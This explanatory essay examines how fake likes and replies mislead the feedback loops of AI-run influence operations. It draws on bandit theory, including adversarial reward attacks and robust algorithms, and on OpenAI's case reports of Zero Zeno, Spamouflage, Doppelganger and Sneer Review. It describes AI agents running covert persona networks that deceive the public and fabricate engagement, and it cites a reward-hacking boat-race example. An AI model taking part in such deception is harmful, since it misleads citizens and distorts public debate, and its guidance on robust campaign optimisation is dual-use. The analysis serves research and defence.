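# Fake engagement as misleading feedback for AI-run influence operations

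## How an automated influence campaign would learn from its audience

An influence operation is a coordinated effort to sway public debate while hiding who is behind it. Governments run such operations against other countries and their own citizens, political parties run them too, and some private firms sell them as a service. Social media companies police a narrower category. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, bans "coordinated inauthentic behaviour". Its *Inauthentic Behavior* policy reserves the term for networks in which false identities are central and the operators work to evade detection or to look authentic. The rule applies regardless of content, so a network of invented people breaks it even if every post is true. Since 2017 Meta has reported taking down more than 200 networks, though that total also includes cyber espionage and organised harassment.

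Influence operations have long relied on people to write the posts and keep the invented personas consistent, but that is changing. Frenkel, Tan and Volz (2026) reported in *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* that Iran, China and groups in Israel had released hundreds of AI agents, programs that operate software and complete tasks on their own. The agents opened fake accounts and coordinated the messaging with minimal human involvement, though the campaigns were crude.

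### The learning loop

Besides producing more posts, software running an influence campaign could track how people respond and use those responses to choose what to post next. *IO Factory* (Schroeder, 2026) describes a simulator for influence campaigns and treats each campaign as a chain of planning, platform action, exposure, interpretation, measurement and adaptation. In simplified form, the software writes several variants of a message, posts them, reads the response, keeps what worked, and uses it as the basis for the next round.

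Suppose a campaign aims to turn people in some country against a trade agreement. It posts the same claim through two fake personas, a worried farmer and a sarcastic student, and compares their likes the next day. If the farmer gets more, the next batch has ten farmers with ten different complaints, and the day after that the campaign builds on the best of those. Advertisers have worked this way for decades. They call the basic comparison an A/B test, in which some people see version A, others see version B, and the advertiser checks which does better.

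In *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) sort AI-enabled campaigns into four levels. At level one, people use a model to write or translate posts. At level two, many synthetic personas post aligned content, still largely under human direction. Level three is the feedback loop, in which agents respond to engagement signals and change their messages or targets with less supervision. At level four, which the researchers consider speculative, agents would also revise the campaign's intermediate goals. The researchers find no clear evidence so far of fully autonomous "swarms" running influence operations at scale, and they expect mixed teams of people and models to come first.

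### What the campaign can measure

The most useful measure for a campaign would be how much it changes what people believe or do. *Maps Without Destinations* (2026), from SKEMA Publika, the think tank of a French business school, defines influence strictly as a change in behaviour compared with what would probably have happened without the campaign. By this standard, platform metrics are at best intermediate variables. No platform reports changes in belief or behaviour, so a campaign has to rely on substitutes, which vary a lot in quality.

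A view means only that a post appeared on a screen. During the 2016 Twitter operation of the Internet Research Agency, a Russian troll farm, one percent of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout, as Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, recount. (They add that the agency also wanted to spread uncertainty and distrust, so the null result does not settle whether it failed.)

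A like takes one tap and often comes from someone who already agreed. Ben Nimmo, a long-time investigator of influence operations, notes in an essay for the Carnegie Endowment (2022) that hyperpartisan Facebook pages can have thousands of followers, but if all of them already support the cause, the message wins no new converts. A follow is a little more informative than a like, since the person has agreed to see future posts. A share spreads the post to other people, but some of them may be shown it as something to mock. Replies are the most informative because they contain words, which a language model can read for anger or agreement, but they are also the easiest kind of engagement for a language model to fabricate.

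Clicking a link takes some effort. Social Media Today, a trade site for marketers, says that Twitter interaction without click-throughs probably means the platform is not delivering results. But a click shows interest, not belief, because people click on things they end up disbelieving.

Press pickup is rarer and worth more, because the story reaches people who never saw the original post. The two campaigns described in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* pursued it directly, using fake journalists and a fake think tank to spread their messages. A published article shows that an outlet ran the piece, but not what readers thought of it.

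Polls come closest to measuring belief, and Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues consider systems that adjust their messaging to polling data. But poll results arrive late and mix the campaign's effect with that of everything else that happened that month, so the campaign could hardly use them to learn whether the farmer was more persuasive than the student. Anyone who wants to automate the loop therefore faces an awkward trade-off, because the signals that arrive quickly and in large numbers are the least direct measures of belief and the easiest to fake.

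Some campaigns have aims other than changing beliefs. In an interview with Jackson and Hendrix (2026), *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren of Clemson University argue that the Russian campaign Storm-1516 mainly tries to change what people talk about. They followed 11 invented stories about the Ukrainian president's supposed luxury purchases. The stories contained words that almost nobody had previously connected with him, such as "Cartier", so the researchers could count messages on X that paired his name with the new word. In the week after a story appeared, it made up about 8% of all talk about him on average. For a campaign with that aim, a count of mentions comes close to measuring the goal itself, but a raw count can still mislead because it includes posts by the influencers the campaign used to plant the story.

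Human engagement may hardly matter for some operations. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues point to the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which duplicates articles across hundreds of web domains and gets little human traffic. They infer that its main audience is the software that collects text for training language models.

### Where fake engagement comes from

Authentic engagement comes from real people who do not work for the operation and are not paid to respond. Inauthentic engagement has three sources, and the operator knows more about some of them than others.

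Own-network engagement comes from accounts that the operation controls. Nimmo describes a video that Spamouflage, a pro-Chinese operation, released in November 2020. A cluster of Twitter accounts with cartoon cats as profile pictures posted it and retweeted one another, but no other accounts joined in. The Facebook page that carried the video had zero followers. Operations can do this more elaborately with language models. OpenAI caught one, Sneer Review, writing replies to its own posts. In these cases the operator can tell which responses are its own, but the part of the operation that analyzes engagement may not use that information.

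Commercial sellers supply engagement cheaply. NATO StratCom COE's *Social Media Manipulation 2020* (2020) reports that 300 euros bought 323,202 views and 9,690 likes, among other things. Buyers know how much engagement they ordered but may not have a list of the accounts that delivered it.

Third-party bot engagement comes from automated accounts that belong neither to the operation nor to a seller it paid. A spam bot that replies to every post with a certain keyword will reply to propaganda too. Because nobody ordered this engagement, the operator has no order or account list to check it against. The platforms may be unable to help either, since *Fake accounts on social media, epistemic uncertainty* argues that the companies probably cannot tell how many of their accounts are fake.

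In practice, the sources of fake engagement overlap. *Hungary for more* (Murray, Linvill and Warren, 2026) describes a Storm-1516 campaign around Hungary's 2026 election that combined influencers who were probably paid, a network of commercial marketing accounts and a set of inauthentic accounts. Accounts also change owners, so a third-party bot could later become part of an operation. Jacob Wallis of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, writing in the same Carnegie Endowment collection as Nimmo, recalls Twitter accounts that had advertised Indonesian IT support or adult entertainment and then suddenly began posting in Chinese about the Hong Kong protests. His team suspected that a proxy for the Chinese government had bought them.

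Contamination is the part of a feedback signal that does not come from the audience the campaign wants to influence. It includes more than fake engagement. If the campaign targets Hungarian voters, a like from a real person in Brazil is also contamination.

### Why the same fake reply can help and harm

Operators fake engagement because a post with many likes looks popular, and apparent popularity changes how people treat it. Avram, Micallef and colleagues (2020) studied this with Fakey, a game in which players respond to news articles that display counts of likes and shares. They found near-perfect correlations between the displayed counts and how players responded to low-credibility articles. According to the summary in Nieman Lab's *Lots of visible likes and shares on social* (2020), people were more likely to share questionable content when they saw that many others had. Sharing false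 content in a game has few consequences, so the size of the effect may not carry over to real feeds, though the direction seems plausible.

Fake engagement can also lead ranking software to show a post to more users. Under its *Inauthentic sharing* policy, Meta limits the reach of posts from people who artificially boost views and engagement to gain distribution. It is less clear how much such boosting achieves. Boichak, Hemsley and colleagues (2021) found that orchestrated amplification of candidates' messages on Twitter in the United States and Germany increased the scale of the activity but mostly failed to reach new audiences.

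A fake reply may help the campaign as output, but it does harm when the campaign reads it back as input. Suppose the same number of real people saw the farmer's post and the student's post, and gave them 5 and 15 likes. If the campaign's own accounts add exactly 200 likes to each, the totals are 205 and 215. The student still leads, but a difference of 10 in the fake likes could erase that lead. If the accounts instead add 200 to the farmer's post and 150 to the student's, perhaps because more of them were active that morning, the totals are 205 and 165, and the loop keeps the farmer even though real people preferred the student.

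Subtracting the fake likes would not necessarily correct the feedback. If people tend to like posts that already look popular, some of the real likes exist only because of the fake ones, and they reflect the boost more than the message's appeal.

### "Sufficient signals"

The most cited worry about automated campaigns assumes that they can learn from how audiences respond. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have persistent identities and memory, coordinate towards shared objectives, adapt in real time to engagement and human responses, need little human oversight and can work across platforms. They expect such swarms to increasingly optimise themselves. "With sufficient signals", they write, swarms "may run millions of micro-A/B tests", spread the winning variants at machine speed and improve far faster than people could.

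A campaign needs many viewers to detect a small difference between two versions of a post. Suppose that 2% of viewers respond to one version and 2.5% to the other. To detect that difference by the usual textbook standard (a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of catching a real difference), a tester needs roughly 14,000 viewers per version, so a million such tests would take about 28 billion views. Bigger differences take far fewer viewers to detect. For 2% against 4%, a tester needs around 1,100 per version. A campaign can also act on weaker evidence by using bandit algorithms, which repeatedly pick among options and shift towards those that have done well, but these algorithms still need responses to learn from.

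Many influence operations have had almost no engagement from real users. The Russian operation Secondary Infektion posted forged documents on more than 300 platforms and forums, but Nimmo reports that it typically failed to attract any. Without that engagement, an AI system that could write a million variants would have had no way to rank them.

Fake engagement makes it easy to misjudge whether a campaign has "sufficient" signals to learn from, because the operator can produce as many as it likes. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues expect swarms to like posts in order to make a narrative appear widely supported. If a swarm also learns from likes, it is learning partly from its own behaviour. "Sufficient" therefore has to mean enough responses from the people the campaign is trying to reach, and a large total is weak evidence of that.

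### The Breakout Scale

Outsiders trying to judge how dangerous an operation is have a similar problem, because they also see mostly counts. In *The Breakout Scale* (Brookings Institution, 2020), Nimmo proposed looking instead at how many platforms the content appears on and how many communities it spreads through. A community here is a group of like-minded people with a common source of news or other content, such as a Facebook group or the readers of a local newspaper. The definitions below follow the Brookings text, and the examples come from Nimmo's Carnegie essay.

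| Category | How far the content spreads | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform | Twitter bots that retweet one another while other users ignore them |
| Two | One community across several platforms, or several communities on one platform | Secondary Infektion in most of its activity |
| Three | Several communities across several social media platforms | Spamouflage in late 2020, when influencers in Hong Kong, Pakistan, the UK and Venezuela picked up its content |
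| Four | Beyond social media, into the mainstream press | A 2017 *Los Angeles Times* article that embedded two tweets from Internet Research Agency accounts |
| Five | Amplification by high-profile individuals, such as celebrities and political candidates | Jeremy Corbyn, then UK opposition leader, presenting leaked documents that Secondary Infektion had planted online |
| Six | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence | Pakistan's government summoning the Swiss ambassador over an event run by the Indian Chronicles operation |

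The rating applies best to single moments, and a long-running operation can jump between categories. Spamouflage's cat-account video was a Category Two moment, but another of its videos reached Category Five when Venezuela's foreign minister retweeted it to 1.7 million followers. More recently, US Vice President JD Vance repeated one of Storm-1516's fabricated stories, according to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026), which would put that story in Category Five.

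Nimmo's scale is useful for judging campaigns whose data is contaminated by fake engagement. Likes from an operation's own accounts do not raise its category, however many there are, because they don't bring the content to a new community. But Nimmo says explicitly that the scale measures potential impact. He treats failure to reach an audience as a sign that a campaign has failed, but he does not take reaching one as proof that it has succeeded.

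*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* points out that the scale is also a poor fit for operations that do not need to go viral. One of its examples is a service that used Claude, the AI company Anthropic's model, to run fake personas for paying clients. Anthropic exposed the service in April 2025 and concluded that such operations call for additional measures, centred on relationship building and integration into communities. A persona that slowly wins the trust of one online group could stay at Category One throughout.

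## What learning theory says about feedback that is partly fake

When a campaign counts the replies to a post, it sees only a total:

observed replies = human replies + fake replies

The same sum holds for likes, shares and follows. The number of human responses depends on how many people see the post and what fraction of them respond, and the campaign needs to know that fraction to pick the better message. If two posts get the same number of human views, the observed difference in replies equals the difference in human replies plus the difference in fake ones.

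### Four ways the signal can fail

Suppose that in the campaign against the trade agreement, 0.2% of the people who see the farmer's post reply to it, and 0.4% of the people who see the student's post reply to that one.

If only 100 people see each post, there is a 55% chance that neither post gets a real reply. Any ranking of the two then depends only on fake engagement, and the campaign can't learn from it which post real people prefer.

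With 10,000 human views each, the posts get 20 and 40 real replies on average. Even without any fakes, this is slightly too little data to tell the two rates apart by the textbook standard described earlier. The formula behind Zarathu's *2 sided equality*, an online sample-size calculator, gives the number of views needed per message:

(0.002 × 0.998 + 0.004 × 0.996) × ((1.96 + 0.84) / 0.002)² = 0.00598 × 1,960,000 ≈ 11,700

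The first bracket measures how much the replies vary by chance. 1.96 corresponds to a 5% false-alarm rate in a two-sided test, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detection. 0.002 is the difference between the two reply rates.

If each post also gets 30 fake replies, the totals become 50 and 70, and the student still leads. But the two posts are unlikely to get exactly the same number of fakes. If the fakes arrive independently and average 30 per 10,000 views, the campaign needs about 23,500 views per message instead of 11,700. If bots reply in batches of ten, with the same average, it needs about 129,000. A campaign that judged by 10,000 views per message would then put the farmer ahead roughly one time in five. This kind of noise slows the campaign, but with enough data it still finds the better message.

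More data does not help when the signal is biased. If the farmer's post gets 50 fake replies and the student's gets 10, the totals are 70 and 50, and the ranking reverses. If the imbalance persists, the totals after 100,000 views are 700 and 500, and the campaign becomes more confident in the wrong answer. Both versions of the example contain 60 fake replies out of 120, so an outsider who knows only that half the replies are fake cannot tell whether they mislead the campaign.

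*Best Arm Identification for Contaminated Bandits* (Altschuler, Brunel and Malek, 2018) studies a model in which each observation has a fixed probability ε of coming from an arbitrary source instead of the true one. If two options are similar enough, it may be impossible to tell which is better, even with infinite data. This depends on the "effective gap", which is the true gap minus the bias that contamination can introduce into each of the two estimates. For outcomes between 0 and 1, such as 0 for no reply and 1 for a reply, contamination can shift an average by at most ε. But reply rates are so low that a tiny ε is enough to hide which post is better. Twenty extra fake replies on the farmer's post, or 0.2% of its views, close the gap.

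The remaining failure is a loop in which apparent success attracts more fakes. Suppose both posts go out every day to 10,000 people, and bots add 50 replies to whichever had the higher total the day before. If the farmer leads on the first day by luck, he gets about 70 replies against 40 on the second day, so the bots add to his total again on the third. But a loop need not mislead. If each post instead draws fakes equal to half its own total from the day before, the totals settle at about 40 and 80, and the student's lead is larger than it would be without bots. A loop does damage when all the fakes go to the leader, or when the campaign stops posting whatever falls behind.

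Software that searches through many messages makes the loop worse, because it moves towards whatever scores well, even when the score is misleading. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a program that learned to play a boat-racing game. It learned to get a high score by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets, and it lost every race. Likewise, if posts that mention cryptocurrency happen to attract spam bots, a campaign that optimises for replies may drift towards writing about cryptocurrency.

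### How little corruption can mislead a learner

Most of the theory on corrupted feedback concerns bandit problems. In each of T rounds, a learner picks one of K options and receives a reward, such as a reply, without knowing any option's average reward in advance. The learner's "regret" is the reward it loses compared with always picking the best option. Good algorithms keep regret to the order of log T, which only doubles when T goes from a thousand to a million.

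Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, attacked two popular algorithms, ε-greedy and UCB (upper confidence bound). ε-greedy usually picks the option with the best average reward so far and occasionally picks at random. UCB adds a bonus to the average of any option it has rarely tried, then picks the option with the highest sum. The attacker sees each choice and reward before the learner receives the reward, and can change the reward by any amount. Over T rounds, this attacker can make either algorithm choose an inferior option in all but a vanishing share of rounds, and the total change needed grows only as log T. In one simulation of 10,000 rounds, ε-greedy picked the inferior option 9,994 times under attack and 6 times without it. Zuo (2020), in *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits*, reduced the total change needed to attack UCB to about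 √(log T) and proved the first lower bound on it.

The attack of Jun and colleagues works by lowering the rewards of the better options. Once an option looks bad, the algorithm rarely picks it, so the attacker needs to make few further changes. Fake likes and replies instead raise the reward of the option they are attached to. To promote an inferior option this way, the attacker has to add to its reward in nearly every round, so the total amount of fake reward grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T. The attack therefore doesn't show that a handful of fake likes can wreck a campaign's learning.

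That makes them inefficient for an attacker who can corrupt only a limited amount of feedback. But much of the fake engagement around an influence operation is not meant to mislead the learner with as little corruption as possible. If the campaign's own accounts like every post, the total corruption grows in proportion to T, the number of rounds.

Golrezaei, Manshadi and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Product Rankings Robust to Fake Users*, found a related asymmetry in a model of a shopping site that ranks products by the clicks of T visitors, F of whom are fake and indistinguishable from the rest. They proved that F of order log² T can be enough to make UCB-type algorithms lose an amount proportional to T. Overestimates tend to correct themselves once the fake clicks stop, because the site keeps showing the overrated product and real visitors keep passing it over. Underestimates can be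 permanent, because the site stops showing the product and so gets no new data on it. For a campaign, a short burst of fake likes on a bad message would do temporary damage, while a good message that looked bad early on might never get another try.

Fakes can make a good message look bad by adding views without replies, which lowers its reply rate. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) describes click-fraud bots that repeatedly trigger an advertisement without clicking on it, so that its click rate seems low. Suppose 30,000 bots view the student's post and none of them reply. Its 40 replies now come from 40,000 views, a rate of 0.1%, which is below the farmer's 0.2%.

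*Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) studies a more realistic attacker, who cannot alter genuine feedback and can only add fake records within the normal range. A number of fakes that is a vanishing share of T still misleads UCB and other standard algorithms, again by making the rival options look bad. In an experiment using ratings of ten films and a million records, UCB chose the least popular film 99.68% of the time when the fakes were well timed, but 0.02% of the time when the same fakes were added at random times. Unrelated spam bots do not know what a campaign is testing, so their timing is closer to random, and a modest number of them may do little harm. Zeng and colleagues also note that if genuine feedback keeps arriving on an option the algorithm has dropped, it dilutes the fakes, and the attacker may then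 need a number proportional to T. Old posts that keep collecting real replies could have that effect.

### Algorithms that tolerate some corruption

A campaign could also use a learning algorithm designed to tolerate some false data. Lykouris and colleagues introduced the standard measure of how much is false, called C. It adds up, over all rounds, the largest change an adversary makes to any option's reward in that round. For yes-or-no responses, C is roughly the number of corrupted rounds. Their algorithm runs several learners in parallel at different speeds. The slow learners sample few rounds, so they receive few of the fake responses, and their decisions can override those of the fast learners.

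*Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) gives a simpler algorithm. It never drops an option for good, and at each stage it uses only the data from the stage before, so old corruption stops mattering. As a result, the amount of corruption, C, adds to the ordinary regret instead of multiplying it.

Two recent papers extend these results. *Online Learning to Rank under Corruption* (Ghaffari, Sitaraman and colleagues, 2025) studies ranked lists under click fraud, the same kind of problem the shopping site has. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (Di and Gu, 2026) allows the true rewards to change over time and describes each option by d features, which for a message might include its tone and topic. The table leaves out constants and minor logarithmic factors. Δ is the gap in average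 reward between better and worse options, and Σ is a sum over the worse options.

| Result | Does the learner need to know how much is fake? | Bound on regret |
|---|---|---|
| Lykouris and colleagues | No | (K·C + log T) · Σ(1/Δ) |
| Gupta and colleagues | No | K·C + log T · Σ(1/Δ) |
| Golrezaei and colleagues, with a fixed set of products | Yes | F + log T |
| Golrezaei and colleagues, with a fixed set of products | No | F · log T |
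| Ghaffari and colleagues | No | K·C + K · log T / Δ |
| Di and Gu | Yes | √(d·T·log K) + d·C |

The bounds rest on different assumptions about what the adversary can see. In the models of Lykouris and colleagues and of Gupta and colleagues, the adversary can react to the learner's past choices but must fix its corruption of every option before the learner makes the current choice. Bots that reply to a post act after the campaign has chosen it, so they fit what Di and Gu call "strong" corruption. Strong corruption is especially harmful to algorithms that give extra weight to feedback on options they seldom pick. If an algorithm picks a message 1% of the time, it may multiply the response by 100 to compensate, and a single fake reply then counts as 100. Di and Gu's algorithm avoids those weights, and its bound matches the best possible one up to logarithmic factors. No algorithm can avoid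 a loss of order d·C under strong corruption.

These guarantees would be useful to an influence operation when C is small compared with T. The algorithm from Gupta and colleagues can tolerate C up to about √(T/K) with almost no loss in a standard hard case. With two messages and a million rounds, that is about 700 corrupted rounds, or 0.07% of the total. If fakes make up a constant share of the feedback, C grows in proportion to T, and so does the loss the guarantees allow.

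Low response rates add to the difficulty. With 60 fake replies, a loss of the order of C means about 60 real replies. The campaign would have to show people the farmer's post instead of the student's 30,000 times to lose that many.

The method of Ghaffari and colleagues has a similar problem. It splits the data into blocks and takes the median of each, so a few corrupted clicks have little influence. It worked well in tests on data from Yelp, MovieLens and LastFM, and in representative experiments it cut regret by 97.35% compared with a standard algorithm without protection. But the median of a block of yes-or-no responses is "yes" only if most people in the block responded. For the student's post, that would happen in about one of every 21,000 blocks of three viewers. Almost every median would be "no", so the campaign would have very little to learn from.

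Everitt and colleagues prove more generally that, without some assumption about how observed rewards relate to true ones, any learner's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible learner. Their proof pairs each possible world with one in which good and bad are swapped and the corruption is changed so that the learner sees the same data. The totals of 70 and 50 are ambiguous in the same way. If the 50 is 40 real replies and 10 fakes, the 70 could contain fewer real replies (20, with 50 fakes) or more (60, with 10 fakes). The campaign needs information beyond the totals to know which.

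### Can the operator subtract its own accounts?

An operator often has such information, because it created many of the fake accounts itself. This is the main objection to the idea that influence operations will fool themselves, and it is a good one for engagement from the operator's own network. If a single team runs all the accounts and gives a complete list of them to the software that measures responses, it can remove the 50 and 10 fakes and recover the true counts of 20 and 40. An incomplete list can also be enough. In this example, removing the same share of the fakes from both posts restores the ranking if that share is above half, because the numbers of remaining fakes then differ by less than the real difference of 20. An operator whose swarm learns from its own likes has therefore made a bookkeeping mistake that a competent operator could avoid.

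Third-party bots are harder to deal with, because the operator can only guess which accounts to remove.

An operator that buys engagement can subtract the number it ordered, but this works only if the seller delivers that number, which purchase experiments can check. Suppose the operator orders 50 replies for the farmer's post and none for the student's, and the seller delivers 75. The farmer's post then has 95 replies, of which 20 are real. Subtracting 50 leaves 45, still more than the student's 40.

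Golrezaei and colleagues' algorithm for a known number of fakes is more cautious. It widens the margin of error on each product by F divided by the number of times the product has received feedback, rather than subtracting anything. With F at 60, the two margins together exceed the real gap between the farmer and the student until each post has 60,000 views, even without allowing for ordinary chance variation.

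Subtraction can also fail for organisational reasons. One contractor may write the posts, another run the fake accounts that amplify them, and a third analyse the results. The analyst then needs the second contractor's list of fake accounts, and that contractor has a motive to leave accounts off the list if its pay depends on engagement.

Everitt and colleagues find that learners can do much better when they get information about an option from a source that the same corruption does not affect. A campaign could use opinion polls this way, though polls are too slow and coarse to rank individual posts.

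Finally, a complete list lets the operator remove the fake replies but not their influence on real people. *Causal Effects with Unobserved Unit Types in Interacting Human-AI Systems (2026)* simulates a dating platform with 200 users, half of them bots posing as people, and the platform cannot tell which are which. The bots start threads of cynical complaints about dating, while the humans write positive or neutral posts. Each user sees a feed of up to four such threads. Once people have read and answered the bots' threads, deleting what the bots wrote does not recover what the people would have written without them.

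### Ranking systems can turn fake replies into real reach

The extra reach that fake engagement can bring also distorts the comparison between messages, even when the operator can remove every fake.

Suppose the farmer's post gets 50 fake replies, and the ranking system responds by showing it to 30,000 people instead of 10,000. At a rate of 0.2%, it draws 60 real replies. The student's post, still at 10,000 views, draws 40, a rate of 0.4%. The operator has a perfect list of the fakes and removes all 50, but the farmer's post still leads by 60 to 40, even though its message is weaker and every remaining reply is genuine. Exposure has become a confounder, a factor that differs between the two posts along with their wording, so the campaign cannot attribute the difference in replies to the wording.

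Dividing by views solves this case if the view counts exclude bots and the additional viewers resemble the original ones, but the additional viewers may be different. If the fakes go to the student's post instead, for example, the extra 20,000 viewers might be strangers to the topic who reply at a rate of only 0.05%. The post would then get 40 replies from its first 10,000 viewers and 10 from the strangers, for a total of 50 from 30,000, or 0.17%. That is lower than the farmer's 0.2%, even though the student's post did twice as well with the same kind of audience. A proper A/B test avoids this problem by randomly assigning similar people to each version, but a campaign that posts through fake personas leaves the choice of audience largely to the platform.

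Fake replies can also reduce a post's reach, since Meta limits the reach of posts whose engagement it judges artificial. If fake replies cause a platform to cut the student's post from 10,000 human views to 4,000, the post gets 16 real replies and falls behind the farmer's 20. The size of any boost is also uncertain, because Boichak and colleagues found that orchestrated amplification mostly failed to reach new audiences. An operator would therefore have trouble correcting for the ranking system, since it may not know whether the fake replies raised or lowered the post's reach.

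Whether the campaign has made a mistake depends partly on its goal. If it only wants reach, and fake replies reliably bring reach, it is sensible to favour posts that attract them. The mistake would be to credit the farmer for the reach and write ten more farmers, who will do no better than the first unless they also attract fake replies.

When a ranking system responds to fake engagement, the distribution of each option's genuine rewards can change. The robust bandit algorithms of Lykouris and colleagues and Gupta and colleagues don't protect against this, because they assume that distribution stays fixed whatever the adversary does in individual rounds.

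## AI developers' reports of campaigns that replied to themselves

When an operation uses ChatGPT to write both a post and the replies to it, all of that text passes through OpenAI's systems. OpenAI's investigators can search social media for the same wording. If they find the post on one account and the replies on ten others, they know the public did not write those replies. A single match proves little, because anyone can copy a short comment, so OpenAI looks for accounts that repeatedly post text from the same ChatGPT users.

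AI developers can have unusually direct evidence that a campaign replied to itself. An outsider who sees ten replies from ten accounts has to guess whether the accounts are genuine.

### Faking engagement and attracting it

OpenAI's *AI and Covert Influence Operations* (2024) covers five operations from Russia, China, Iran and Israel. It distinguishes between faking engagement, for example by generating replies to one's own posts, and attracting it from real people. Several of the operations faked engagement, and none attracted it. A companion post, *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024), says slightly more cautiously that none attracted it "to a meaningful degree". None of the five rose above Category Two on the Breakout Scale.

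STOIC, an Israeli political campaign firm, ran one of these campaigns, which OpenAI nicknamed Zero Zeno. One set of accounts posted short texts on Instagram and X, mostly about the Gaza war, and another set replied. The operation generated both the posts and the replies with ChatGPT. Sometimes two accounts with the same profile picture replied to the same post. OpenAI found little or no engagement from anyone else, though Meta and X had already disabled many of the accounts, so the remaining engagement counts may be incomplete.

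Spamouflage, a pro-Chinese operation, also replied to itself in April 2024. One of its X accounts criticised the Chinese dissident Cai Xia and drew ten replies, all from accounts that used the operation's text. For some Spamouflage posts, the only views seemed to come from OpenAI's investigators, whom the operators could have mistaken for a real audience.

The Russian operation Doppelganger drew a negative reaction from real people on 9GAG, a site for sharing memes. Three to five accounts answered each of its posts with messages like "hahaha" or "lol". Most of these accounts were created on the same day, and none engaged with anything except the campaign's content. Many other users called them bots. A typical post got 5 to 10 upvotes, mainly from the campaign's own accounts, and 15 to 200 downvotes.

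Those hostile replies suggest that subtracting an operator's own accounts may not be enough to correct its data. If Doppelganger had removed every "hahaha", the remaining replies would all have been authentic, but many of them were reactions to the fake replies. They showed that the disguise had failed and revealed little about whether the message persuaded anyone. A program that only counted replies would have scored them as a success. To detect this, it would have had to read the replies or check the downvotes.

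Doppelganger's posts on X typically had around 1,000 shares but no likes or replies. OpenAI inferred from this mismatch that the shares were inauthentic. That inference is reasonable, but it doesn't show whether the shares came from the operation's own accounts or from a seller.

Another Russian operation, Bad Grammar, posted comments on other people's Telegram channels, and very few of them got a like or a reply. It also occasionally generated what looked like private messages to another Telegram user. Based on the texts, OpenAI thinks this user was a cryptocurrency scammer. The scammer may well have been a real person who answered promptly and at length, but the answers would still have been useless for judging what the campaign's audience thought.

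### Campaigns with almost nothing to measure

OpenAI's *Corrupt Comment* (2024) describes an operation whose fake accounts replied to real people rather than to one another. Their targets were senior figures at the Anti-Corruption Foundation, which the late Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny founded. The operators generated English comments attacking the foundation and posted them on X under its members' posts, many of which were in Russian. Most of the fake accounts had no followers, and they received no replies.

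Corrupt Comment therefore had no feedback to mislead it, and it doesn't seem to have looked for any. OpenAI saw no indication that the operation used the models to read or analyse social media posts, or even to write relevant replies to the posts it commented on. It produced many variations on one accusation and posted them wherever the foundation's members had written something.

STORM-2035, a campaign with likely links to Iran, did only slightly better. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), its typical tweets got 150 to 350 views and no likes, shares or comments. At 250 views per tweet, it would have to post each message 47 times to reach the 11,700 views needed to compare the farmer and the student. That assumes every view was human and that people replied at the rates in the example, although the campaign's typical tweets got no replies.

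### How much of a comment count can be fake

Sneer Review, which the same June 2025 report describes, is the most instructive case because some of its numbers were large. The operation probably originated in China. Usually a "main" account, often apparently created just for that purpose, published a post and a series of other accounts replied. On TikTok, the screen names of these accounts often did not match the language they wrote in. For example, an account with a Korean name commented in Urdu.

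One TikTok video made a false accusation against Mahrang Baloch, a Pakistani activist who has criticised Chinese investment in Balochistan. The operation generated 220 comments for the video, and TikTok displayed 199 comments under it. OpenAI concluded that AI had produced most of the visible comments. These numbers do not prove that, because the operators may not have posted every comment they generated and TikTok may have removed some. But it is true if at least 100 of the generated comments were among the 199 displayed, which seems likely.

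The network also posted one of its TikTok videos on Facebook, this time without AI-generated comments. The Facebook post got no comments, but it did get more than 1,000 likes and 21 shares. OpenAI regards that combination as a sign of inauthentic engagement, especially as neither of the operation's Facebook pages had any followers. The two platforms have different audiences, so this is not a controlled experiment, but a program that ranked them by comments would have put TikTok first largely because the operation had posted its own comments there.

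The combined 25,000 likes on Sneer Review's two TikTok videos are harder to explain. If a different account posted each of the 220 comments and all of those accounts liked both videos, they would account for 440 likes, less than 2% of the total. Even ten times as many accounts would leave most of the likes unexplained. Those likes may have come from real viewers, a seller of likes, unrelated bots or parts of the network that OpenAI did not find.

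Tweets by Sneer Review's main account typically got around 10,000 views each, but nobody outside X can check who the viewers were. OpenAI therefore made its rating of the operation conditional. If the figures for X and TikTok were authentic, the operation would be at the low end of Category Three. OpenAI would lower the rating if evidence emerged that most of the likes and views were as inauthentic as most of the comments.

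Because it is unclear whether the likes were real, it is also unclear what the operators could have learned from them. If most were real, a program that learned from likes could have done reasonably well, while one that learned from comments would mostly have measured Sneer Review's own fake comments. If the likes were fake too, neither program would have worked.

Sneer Review also generated dozens of fake Chinese comments criticising *Reversed Front*, a Taiwanese game about resistance to the Chinese Communist Party, and used them as the basis for a long article claiming that the game had met with a widespread backlash. Anyone who later searched the web for public opinion about the game, including a colleague of the operators, could have found the article and taken it as evidence.

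### Hired commenters and staged arguments

OpenAI traced the operation High Five to Comm&Sense Inc, a marketing company in the Philippines. The operation praised President Ferdinand "Bongbong" Marcos and criticised Vice-President Sara Duterte, usually in comments of ten words or fewer. The company ran five TikTok channels that posted the same videos with different captions, and dozens of other accounts commented on them. According to OpenAI, the commenting accounts posted no videos, followed nobody and typically had 10 followers or fewer.

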